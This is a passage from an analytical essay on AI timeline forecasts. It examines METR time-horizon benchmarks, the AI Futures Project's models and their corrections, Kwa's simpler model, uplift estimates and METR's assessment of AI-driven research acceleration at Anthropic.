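To illustrate this bias with invented numbers, suppose AI makes half of all developers 1.1 times as fast and the other half twice as fast. If only the first half join the study, the measured speed-up would be 1.1, although an even mix of both groups would finish the same work 1.4 times as fast. As models improve, more developers may refuse to work without them, and the bias could grow. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that METR has also tried analysing transcripts of coding agents automatically, which doesn't require anybody to give up AI.

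Faster coding also speeds up only part of a software project. Suppose writing code is 40% of the work of releasing software, and AI makes that part three times as fast without changing the rest. Releases then rise by 36%, and even infinitely fast coding would raise them by only 67%. A benchmark could therefore measure coding ability perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how much faster a whole project will go.

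### What a gap costs in time

Suppose the measured horizon is 16 hours at the end of 2026, the longest that METR could measure reliably with version 1.1, and that it doubles every four months. A milestone such as AGI arrives when the horizon on real work reaches some threshold. Let k be the real horizon today as a fraction of the measured one, and let g be the number of times the real horizon doubles for each doubling of the measured one. The wait in months is then

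4 × log₂(threshold / 16k) / g

with the threshold in hours. If scores match real ability, k and g are both 1. The other columns of the table start with a real horizon a tenth as long as the measured one.

| Threshold | No gap | Constant gap (g = 1) | Widening gap (g = 0.75) | Widening gap (g = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 14 months | 27 months | 36 months | 54 months |
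| One working year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 41 months | 55 months | 82 months |
| 100 working years (200,000 hours) | 54 months | 68 months | 90 months | 135 months |

As in the earlier example about hard-to-check tasks, a constant tenfold gap delays the date by only about 13 months, whatever the threshold. With a threshold of one working year, the date moves from spring 2029 to the middle of 2030, which is still a short timeline. Even Naam's 33-fold gap would delay it by only 20 months, to around the end of 2030, if the gap stayed constant.

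A gap that widens as tasks get longer causes a much longer delay. If g is 0.5, AI would reach the one-year threshold in late 2033, almost seven years from now. Even if g is 0.75, the measured horizon would have passed 100 working years by the time AI could do real tasks that take one working year.

The choice of threshold can matter more than a constant gap. Raising it from a month to 100 years adds 41 months to the forecast, and nobody knows where it should be. The AI Futures Project reported that in early 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At this pace, that change shortens the forecast by about six months.

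All these figures assume steady exponential growth. The constant gap would cause a delay of 27 months if the doubling time were eight months, and less than 13 months if growth were superexponential. Starting from METR's latest horizon of about 40 hours instead of 16 would make every date in the first two columns about five months earlier.

Short timelines therefore need more than the weak form of benchmark validity, in which models with higher scores are better at real work, but less than the strong form, in which scores follow real ability closely enough to show when AGI arrives. The weak form could hold in every column of the table, including those where AGI is more than a decade away. A short timeline based on time horizons needs real ability to grow nearly as fast as the scores. METR's evidence from messier tasks and other fields supports that growth rate, but Naam's comparison from June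 to October is evidence against it.

A lab could test this on its own work by taking a random sample of its researchers' tasks and estimating how long each one takes a skilled person. Experts would attempt some of the tasks that AI failed, to find out how many were impossible. The lab would count a task as done only if the researcher who needed the work could use it without major changes. It would run each new model on the same sample for at least a year. If the measured horizon doubled every four months, the real horizon would grow eightfold over the year with a constant gap, but only 2.8-fold with g at 0.5. Over four months, the period Naam had data for, the difference is smaller, with growth of 2-fold or 1.4-fold.

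## Which inputs move the dates in models built on capability trends

Doubts about time horizons affect a forecast only through the calculation that turns a horizon into a date. The AI Futures Project has published its calculations since April 2025, so anyone can change one input and see how far the date moves. Its first model came with the scenario *AI 2027*. The group replaced that model in December 2025 and updated the new one in April and August 2026. METR's Thomas Kwa has built a much smaller version that helps show which of the many inputs matter.

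### The AI 2027 model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a leading lab will have a superhuman coder, a harder milestone to reach than an Automated Coder (AC). To have a superhuman coder, the lab must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

The simpler of the forecasters' two methods extends the trend in time horizons. In March 2025 the longest 80% horizon was 15 minutes, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon required was 1.5 working months, while Eli Lifland's was ten working years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on real work timed with the best engineers, but he required a much longer one on METR's tasks because they are tidier and the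 human times come from less expert people.

Each forecaster put 40 to 45% probability on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and most of the rest on a constant doubling time. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach each threshold, counting from March 2025 and excluding any help AI gives to research.

| Growth of the horizon | To 1.5 months (10 doublings) | To ten years (16.3 doublings) |
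|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the threshold moves the date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if growth is superexponential. The shape of the curve therefore changes the date directly and also determines how much the threshold matters.

With Lifland's inputs, the full model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. Both dates are much earlier than the table implies, mostly because the model includes the assumption that AI would speed up research along the way. By a rough calculation, that assumption moved the first date about a year and a half earlier and the second nearly three years earlier.

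### titotal's critique

A physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model in June 2025, aimed mainly at its superexponential curve. As the background section showed, such a curve reaches infinity after a fixed time, here 45 months, regardless of the threshold or the starting horizon. An AI that started with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would reach Lifland's ten-year threshold only eight months after one that started at 15 minutes.

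titotal also showed that the historical data could not settle the shape. Two curves that fitted METR's data about equally well gave very different horizons for 2030, one of a few months and the other infinite. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the data, but defends superexponential growth on two grounds. The first is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's definition, so if AI can reach that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the curve has to steepen somewhere. The second is that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more of the same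 planning skill, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new skills.

The first argument is sound, given the definition, but it doesn't show where the steepening begins. It could begin at a horizon of one day or ten years, and the forecast depends on an early start. The second argument is weakest for the shorter horizons, which are the only ones measured so far. The forecasters nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%.

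They did accept that titotal had found an error in the code. The model estimated how much AI would speed up progress at each point between the present and the superhuman coder. If the speed-up was 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the forecasters meant the figure halfway to be

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

so that only the part above 1 grew exponentially. The code instead calculated

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

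and so gave AI far too much credit for helping early on. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards. It implied that AI had already sped up research a great deal since 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was 3 to 30%. Fixing the error moved the date nine months later.

The group also made other corrections prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson. Together, all the changes moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. Checking the code and equations therefore moved the date by more than two years without any new evidence about AI. The AI Futures Project calls this sort of revision normal in a young field, which is fair.

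### The second method

The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of research engineering tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best people on it and then added time for everything the benchmark leaves out. Lifland added 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, and 15.5 for four other gaps, with every figure measured at the 2024 pace of progress.

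The forecasters fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which implied that AI would reach the top level in 2026. But titotal pointed out that the simulation didn't use this curve. Instead, each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The benchmark scores therefore influenced the result only through the forecasters' judgement.

With this method's equations unchanged, different people's estimates moved the median date by up to five years. Jurkovic's inputs gave 2027, Lifland's gave 2028, and those of professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 2032.

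### From a time horizon to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still starts from the time horizon, but uses it only to estimate how much effective compute AC requires. The forecaster chooses the horizon that an AC would have. The model then works out how much effective compute each past doubling of the horizon took, and extends that relationship to the chosen horizon.

The shape of the curve matters a lot at this step, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the horizon doubles every four months, and AC is ten doublings away. At these rates, a doubling now takes 2.3 times as much effective compute.

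| Each doubling needs, on a logarithmic scale | Effective compute for AC | Wait at 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 220 times today's | 2.2 years |
| The same | 4,000 times | 3.3 years |
| 10% more | 540,000 times | 5.3 years |

The next step is a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match how much AI helps programmers now and reach 100% at AC. As AI takes over more tasks, the lab gets more coding done, but with diminishing returns. Four times as many programmers working in parallel speed up the work only about twofold. Faster coding lets the lab run more experiments, up to the limit set by its compute. Those experiments improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute and lets AI do more of the coding.

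Once AC arrives, the horizon no longer affects the results. They then depend mainly on research taste, and on whether it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the median case, it improves slightly too slowly. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's speed-up to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster instead.

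### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's central estimates, the new model gave December 2031 as the arrival date for the superhuman coder, about five years later than the old model did with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project divided the difference into four parts.

New estimates for the inputs added about one year, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons grew more slowly than the group had expected. Slower projected growth in the leading lab's compute and staff added another year. Treating compute for experiments as a limit on research, which the old model had not done, added a third year.

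The largest part, about two years, came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. The old equations left out diminishing returns to research, as the background section described, and the interpolation error exaggerated the early speed-up. Even without the error, the old interpolation method gave a larger early speed-up than the new one.

So at least three of the five years came from changes to the equations and the code, and only about half a year came from a measurement of AI. A sensitivity analysis of the old model would have missed most of this shift because it could vary only that model's existing inputs.

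The new model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for AC, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages.

### What moves the date of AC

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs, by Kwa's count, and three of them mostly determine the date of AC: the present doubling time of the horizon, the horizon that AC requires, and whether successive doublings get easier. The third causes the large swings described in the background section, from 2028 to 2049 by Kwa's account and by five years with Kokotajlo's settings.

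In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought the fast trend since 2024 would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as labs ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning. New models were still on the fast trend by April 2026, and the AI Futures Project revised its inputs. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut his threshold for AC from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

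A simplified calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes. It starts from an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours, about the longest in early 2026, and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Inputs | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year threshold, 5.5-month doubling | 66 months | 39 months |
| One-year threshold, 5.5-month doubling | 57 months | 37 months |
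| Three-year threshold, four-month doubling | 48 months | 29 months |
| One-year threshold, four-month doubling | 42 months | 27 months |

Together, the two changes bring AC forward by two years in the first column and about one in the second. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half. Most of the shift in both columns comes from the doubling time, which is reassuring because METR can measure it. Kokotajlo had no measurement to support the lower threshold, and the group acknowledges that AC may not correspond to any finite horizon.

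### Kwa's eight inputs

Kwa's model of February 2026, from the METR note discussed earlier, has eight inputs and doesn't use time horizons at all. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Effective compute is C times S, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the first equation divides L by 1 − f. For example, if AI does half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour.

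The exponent α sets how much research speeds up with more labour, and ζ does the same for compute. The parameter β sets how much harder improvements become to find, and v sets how quickly growth in effective compute turns into automation.

Kwa made three cautious assumptions: that horizons don't grow superexponentially, that AI never automates quite all of the research, and that extra work on one task can't make up for a lack of work on another. He also used equations in which more compute always speeds up research, without any ceiling, and this fourth assumption favours earlier dates. His median date for 99% automation was 2032.

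The speed of automation, v, was one of the two inputs that mattered most. Kwa thought 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2, which means that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The table shows what this implies for 99% automation, with effective compute growing at a constant 13-fold a year, Kwa's starting rate. The starting point is 37.5% automation in January 2026, the middle of his range for that date.

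| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2,100-fold | Start of 2029 |
| 2.85 | 2 million-fold | Autumn 2031 |
| 4.2 | 2 billion-fold | Spring 2034 |

The other was β, which determines how much more research input it takes to keep software efficiency growing at the same rate. Once software is 1,000 times as efficient as today's, it takes eight times as much input if β is 0.3, and 1,000 times as much if β is 1. Even so, Kwa found that a β of 0.9 delayed the median only to 2034. Slow automation delayed it to 2036 only when 1/v was above 3.6. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2036, unless progress stalled or somebody deliberately slowed it.

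The balance between labour and compute hardly affected the date, because both grow quickly in his model. With α at 0.2, which is typical of his ranges, even 99% automation makes research only 2.5 times as fast as it would be with none, if compute and software stay the same.

Kwa's model gives similar dates to the larger model without the input he distrusted, so a short or medium timeline doesn't require superexponential horizons. His inputs are still educated guesses, and he wrote up the whole model in about 15 hours. Lifland thought it gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa said he was less certain overall than the model implied.

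### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project came to share some of Kwa's doubts about time horizons. In August 2026 it added two other ways to estimate the effective compute that AC requires. One is based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading labs. It now prefers the uplift method, because forecasters have a clearer idea of how much uplift an AC would give than of its time horizon.

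The simplest version has three inputs. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at AC, and uplift minus 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. These put AC 5 × log₂(19), or about 21, months after August 2026, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time and then combines the three pessimistic changes.

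| Change | Wait | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 months | June 2029 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 50 at AC | 28 months | December 2028 |
| All three | 63 months | Late 2031 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 4 today | 13 months | September 2027 |

No single pessimistic change delays AC by much more than a year. The three delays add up to 31 months, but making all three changes together delays AC by 42 months, because a longer doubling time also lengthens the delays from the other two. Someone who doubts all three inputs should therefore expect AC much later than they would from reading the rows separately.

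Estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04, the low end of METR's February 2026 result, to the average of 4 that Anthropic staff reported in April. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate of 1.7 for all research labour from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Halving the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 delays AC by exactly one doubling time, or five months. If today's uplift is 1.04, the date moves to spring 2030.

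Kokotajlo's doubling time relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the part of uplift above 1 doubled about every two months, or every 3.5 months after adjusting for the unusually strong model used in the second survey. If staff exaggerated that part by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would not change.

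The two surveys aren't closely comparable, however, because the first figure is a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to five months mainly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift grew more slowly.

Epoch AI provides some outside evidence. It used language models to estimate how long the accepted changes from 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimate for a day's work exceeded 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This fits with rising uplift, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The share of very productive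 days also can't be converted into a doubling time for average uplift.

### How independent the three methods are

The revenue method relates the leading lab's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the group estimates that the index is rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold, and then guess what a lab's revenue would be when it first had an AC.

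Kokotajlo considered both the agreement between the three methods, which struck him, and how fast events were moving compared with *AI 2027*. If reality kept moving at 75% of the scenario's speed, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. His overall median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods differ only in how they estimate the effective compute that AC requires. All three use the same projections of compute and staff and the same equations for research. If those projections are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early, even though they will still be close to each other.

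### Which beliefs the inputs test

The next table lists each date shift and the beliefs it tests. The shifts come from different models and milestones, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Input | Change | Effect on the date | Belief it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of horizon growth, AI Futures Model | From doublings getting easier to not getting easier | AC from 2028 to as late as 2049; five years later with Kokotajlo's settings | Benchmark validity, trend continuation |
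| Horizon doubling time and threshold | 5.5 to 4 months; three years to one | AC about 1.5 years earlier | Trend continuation, benchmark validity |
| Growth of compute and staff | Slower, as in the December 2025 model | Superhuman coder about one year later | Trend continuation |
| Compute for experiments | Included as a limit on research | About one year later | Trend continuation, AI speeding up research |
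| Help from AI before full automation of coding | Reduced | About two years later | AI speeding up research |
| Speed of automation (1/v), Kwa's model | 1.5 to 4.2 | 99% automation from about 2029 to 2034 | Benchmark validity |
| Diminishing returns (β), Kwa's model | Raised to 0.9 | 99% automation in 2034 instead of 2032 | Trend continuation |
| Uplift doubling time | 5 to 8 months | AC 13 months later | Trend continuation |
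| Uplift today | 2 to 1.2 | AC 12 months later | None directly; it measures usefulness |
| Uplift at AC | 20 to 50 | AC seven months later | None directly |

Beliefs about benchmark validity shift the dates most, but only in the model that relies on time horizons. Someone who distrusts time horizons can extrapolate uplift instead, which gives a much narrower range of dates. The assumption that trends will continue is harder to avoid, because every model in the table extrapolates something.

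No row tests whether prediction produces understanding or whether the strong form of the bitter lesson is true. The modellers built their answers into the equations. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do would level off at a ceiling of 105%, so it passes 100% if effective compute keeps growing. The forecasters chose a ceiling above 100% because they think it unrealistic that people will always do some important coding tasks better. If the ceiling were 95%, AC would never arrive, however fast compute grew. Kwa's curve never reaches 100%, but it always passes 99%.

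None of the model's 33 inputs is the probability that current methods stall, so a reader who thinks they might has to adjust the forecast separately. Suppose the model gives AC an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If there is a 30% chance that current methods stall before then and nothing replaces them in time, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If the chance is 40%, the probability falls to 48%, and the median moves past 2031.

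The model's assumption about how well AI research ability carries over to other work is largely untested. The AI Futures Project describes its translation of research ability into general ability as very rough. If skills in coding and research carry over poorly, the model could be right about when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives but predict Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) years too early. Doubts about whether AI systems really understand would matter most at this step, but readers can't enter those doubts into the model as a number.

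The models also assume that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Lifland suspects that data will be a bottleneck, at least where labs can't rely on synthetic data, so he lengthens his forecast by hand. The models treat effective compute as a single number that determines what AI can do. The AI Futures Project now calls that idea "increasingly fraught", since labs can improve a model in several ways that don't affect all its abilities equally.

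In August 2026 the group found two mistaken assumptions in its model that changing the inputs would not have exposed. The first was that people were achieving current progress without AI's help, which would have made AC arrive too early. The second was that labs could benefit from new algorithms without taking time to train a new AI, which made progress after AC too fast.

Lifland compensates by putting his own dates later than the model's. In 2025 he chose 2030 for the superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028, and by December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But faster progress can outweigh this caution, and his median for AC moved two years earlier between January and August 2026.

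## Whether AI speeds up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier because they had come to think AI was already speeding up AI research. This fifth belief is separate from the other four. Aschenbrenner reached 2027 by counting orders of magnitude, without relying on it, and Patel adopted it while still thinking models learn poorly on the job. The weak form of the belief is that AI makes research at the leading labs noticeably faster. The strong form is that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, until AI does all the research itself.

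Estimates of the speed-up can refer to three things. Coding uplift is how much faster researchers write code, while labour uplift is how much faster they do all their work, including thinking and meetings. The speed-up of overall progress is how much faster a lab's models improve, and it is usually the smallest because progress also depends on compute.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from a METR study inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute, staffing, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

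Anthropic could refuse requests and redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the argument.

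Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

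The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The unreleased models raise the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate without the newest of them was about 1.7, and that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

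METR also had figures from a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and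 that with AI they now tried far more ideas.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's view that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI might soon be able to. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks.

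### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the speed of overall progress, it must have made researchers about ten times as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first separates software from training compute. Training compute has not grown any faster than before, so software has to supply all of the acceleration. If software used to supply a share w of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and overall progress is now s times as fast, software progress must be

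1 + (s − 1)/w

times as fast. For a doubling, this is 3 if w is a half and 2.5 if w is two-thirds, which matches the range Cotra considers reasonable. Epoch AI's growth rates, fivefold a year for training compute and tenfold for algorithms, give 2.7. Cotra uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that software progress depends equally on research labour L and compute for experiments C, so that it is proportional to

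L^0.5 × C^0.5

If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in software progress. Making that progress 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A lab that has made faster progress for several months has used up more of the easy improvements, so it needs more labour to keep the same pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10 for this reason, and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

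That adjustment could easily be larger. Suppose software efficiency used to grow fivefold a year but has grown 2.5 times as fast for the past six months, making it 3.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. At the low end of Kwa's range for diminishing returns (β = 0.3), keeping up the faster growth takes 1.4 times as much research effort, which means twice as much labour if compute for experiments hasn't risen above trend. The labour uplift would have to be about 13 instead of 6.25.

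Tenfold uplift of this kind is equivalent to every researcher thinking, reading, writing and talking ten times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same measure and calls it serial labour acceleration. Having ten times as many staff would speed up research much less, because people working in parallel duplicate work and have to wait for one another. If four times as many people only double the speed, which is the AI Futures Model's assumption for programmers, matching a tenfold speed-up by hiring would take 100 times as many people.

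### Self-reports and code

Anthropic's staff report uplift of about this size. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji reactions to estimate how many times faster the best internal model made their own work, and the average in October was about 12. METR treats this as very loose evidence. People answered without much thought, and they may have remembered mainly the tasks where AI helped most.

METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. A survey of speed alone therefore probably overstates labour uplift.

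Code output provides a check that doesn't depend on anybody's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic itself said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) worked out what it might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, and their code output has risen by a factor M, labour uplift is

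U = M^β

provided that AI helps with nothing else. With β at a half and M at 8, U is 2.8.

The formula assumes that coding and other work can replace each other moderately well, but Kwa found that uplift stays between 2.75 and 3.1 even if they replace each other badly or very well. If they do so badly, researchers move their time to other work, and an eightfold rise in total output implies that AI has made coding 23 times as fast. If they do so very well, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and the same rise implies that AI has made coding only about four times as fast.

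Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines for the same purpose, the estimate falls to about 2. Researchers may also produce code that nobody needs, such as an elaborate web page for looking at one experiment. Kwa settled on about 2.5, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

His figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for October, so both could be right, but only if AI now helps with much more than coding. If AI speeds up the rest of the work by a factor n, Kwa's formula becomes

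U = √(M × n)

for people who used to spend half their time coding. A tenfold uplift requires M × n to be 100. If code output had reached 20 times its old level by October, everything else researchers do would have to be five times as fast, including deciding which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. That is a much stronger claim than saying that AI writes most of the code.

Kwa's figure is also compatible with a smaller acceleration. He cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. If software supplies half of all progress, overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, which is within the range METR considered plausible.

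### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues estimated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress due to AI. (The figure is 2^0.8, or 1.74, if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.) That speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the estimated chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

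All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029.

They used several simple extrapolations alongside the AI Futures Model:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
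| Extend the recent growth in research taste along a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
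| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four don't model how further automation would speed up research. They give 2027 or 2028 because recent progress has been fast enough to reach AGI by then without speeding up further. So someone who thinks the feedback from AI to AI research is about to weaken could still accept those dates.

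For the filtered model, the forecasters ran their existing model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs that matched the speed-up they had inferred from METR's assessment. These runs give an earlier date because they include the effect of further automation and usually start with better research taste. In the median run, AI already had as much taste as a median researcher in September 2026. Also requiring that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May moves the date later, because the runs that meet both conditions tend to grow more slowly.

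The February date is hard to believe because AI would have to be doing all the research about three months after it was making no highly significant contribution of its own to the main parts of training. The filter also treats the 1.7-fold speed-up as known, although METR would not have been surprised if overall progress had sped up by only 1.3 times from all causes. When a model gives a result less than a 4% chance, the measurement may be too high. Someone who fully trusted the model would need evidence at least 24 times as likely under a 1.7-fold speed-up as under a smaller one to think the larger speed-up more likely than not.

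The forecasters had good reason not to trust their model much, since they had found several errors in it by August. But if the model is wrong, the few runs that happened to match the new figure are also a poor guide to what comes next. The simple extrapolations are more convincing, but most of them use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Benjamin Todd's separate extrapolation uses the same data as the table's second row, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It projects that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

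### Davidson's feedback loop

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster after it has taken over AI research. Davidson thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that it will lead to an intelligence explosion. He divides the feedback loop into three stages:

1. More capable AI provides more research labour.
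2. More labour increases total research effort, even if compute stays fixed.
3. More research effort makes AI more capable.

Davidson has become much more confident in the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. He has changed his mind less about the second. Progress sped up without faster growth in compute, which is evidence against some economists' prediction that compute would limit research immediately, though it could still do so later. He is also slightly more confident in the third stage, because some of the recent progress came from research getting easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work. Someone who attributes less of the acceleration to AI labour should raise their estimate of the third stage by more.

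An invented example shows why the evidence affects his dates more than his view of an explosion. Suppose one unit of improvement in AI goes through the loop and produces r further units, while compute stays fixed. Those produce r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1/(1 − r)

units. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the total from 2 units to 5, which brings every milestone closer, but the loop still dies out. Only an r of 1 or more makes the process keep going by itself. Evidence that AI is better at research than people had thought raises r, and it also shows that full automation has less far to go. The second effect moves the date even if r never reaches 1.

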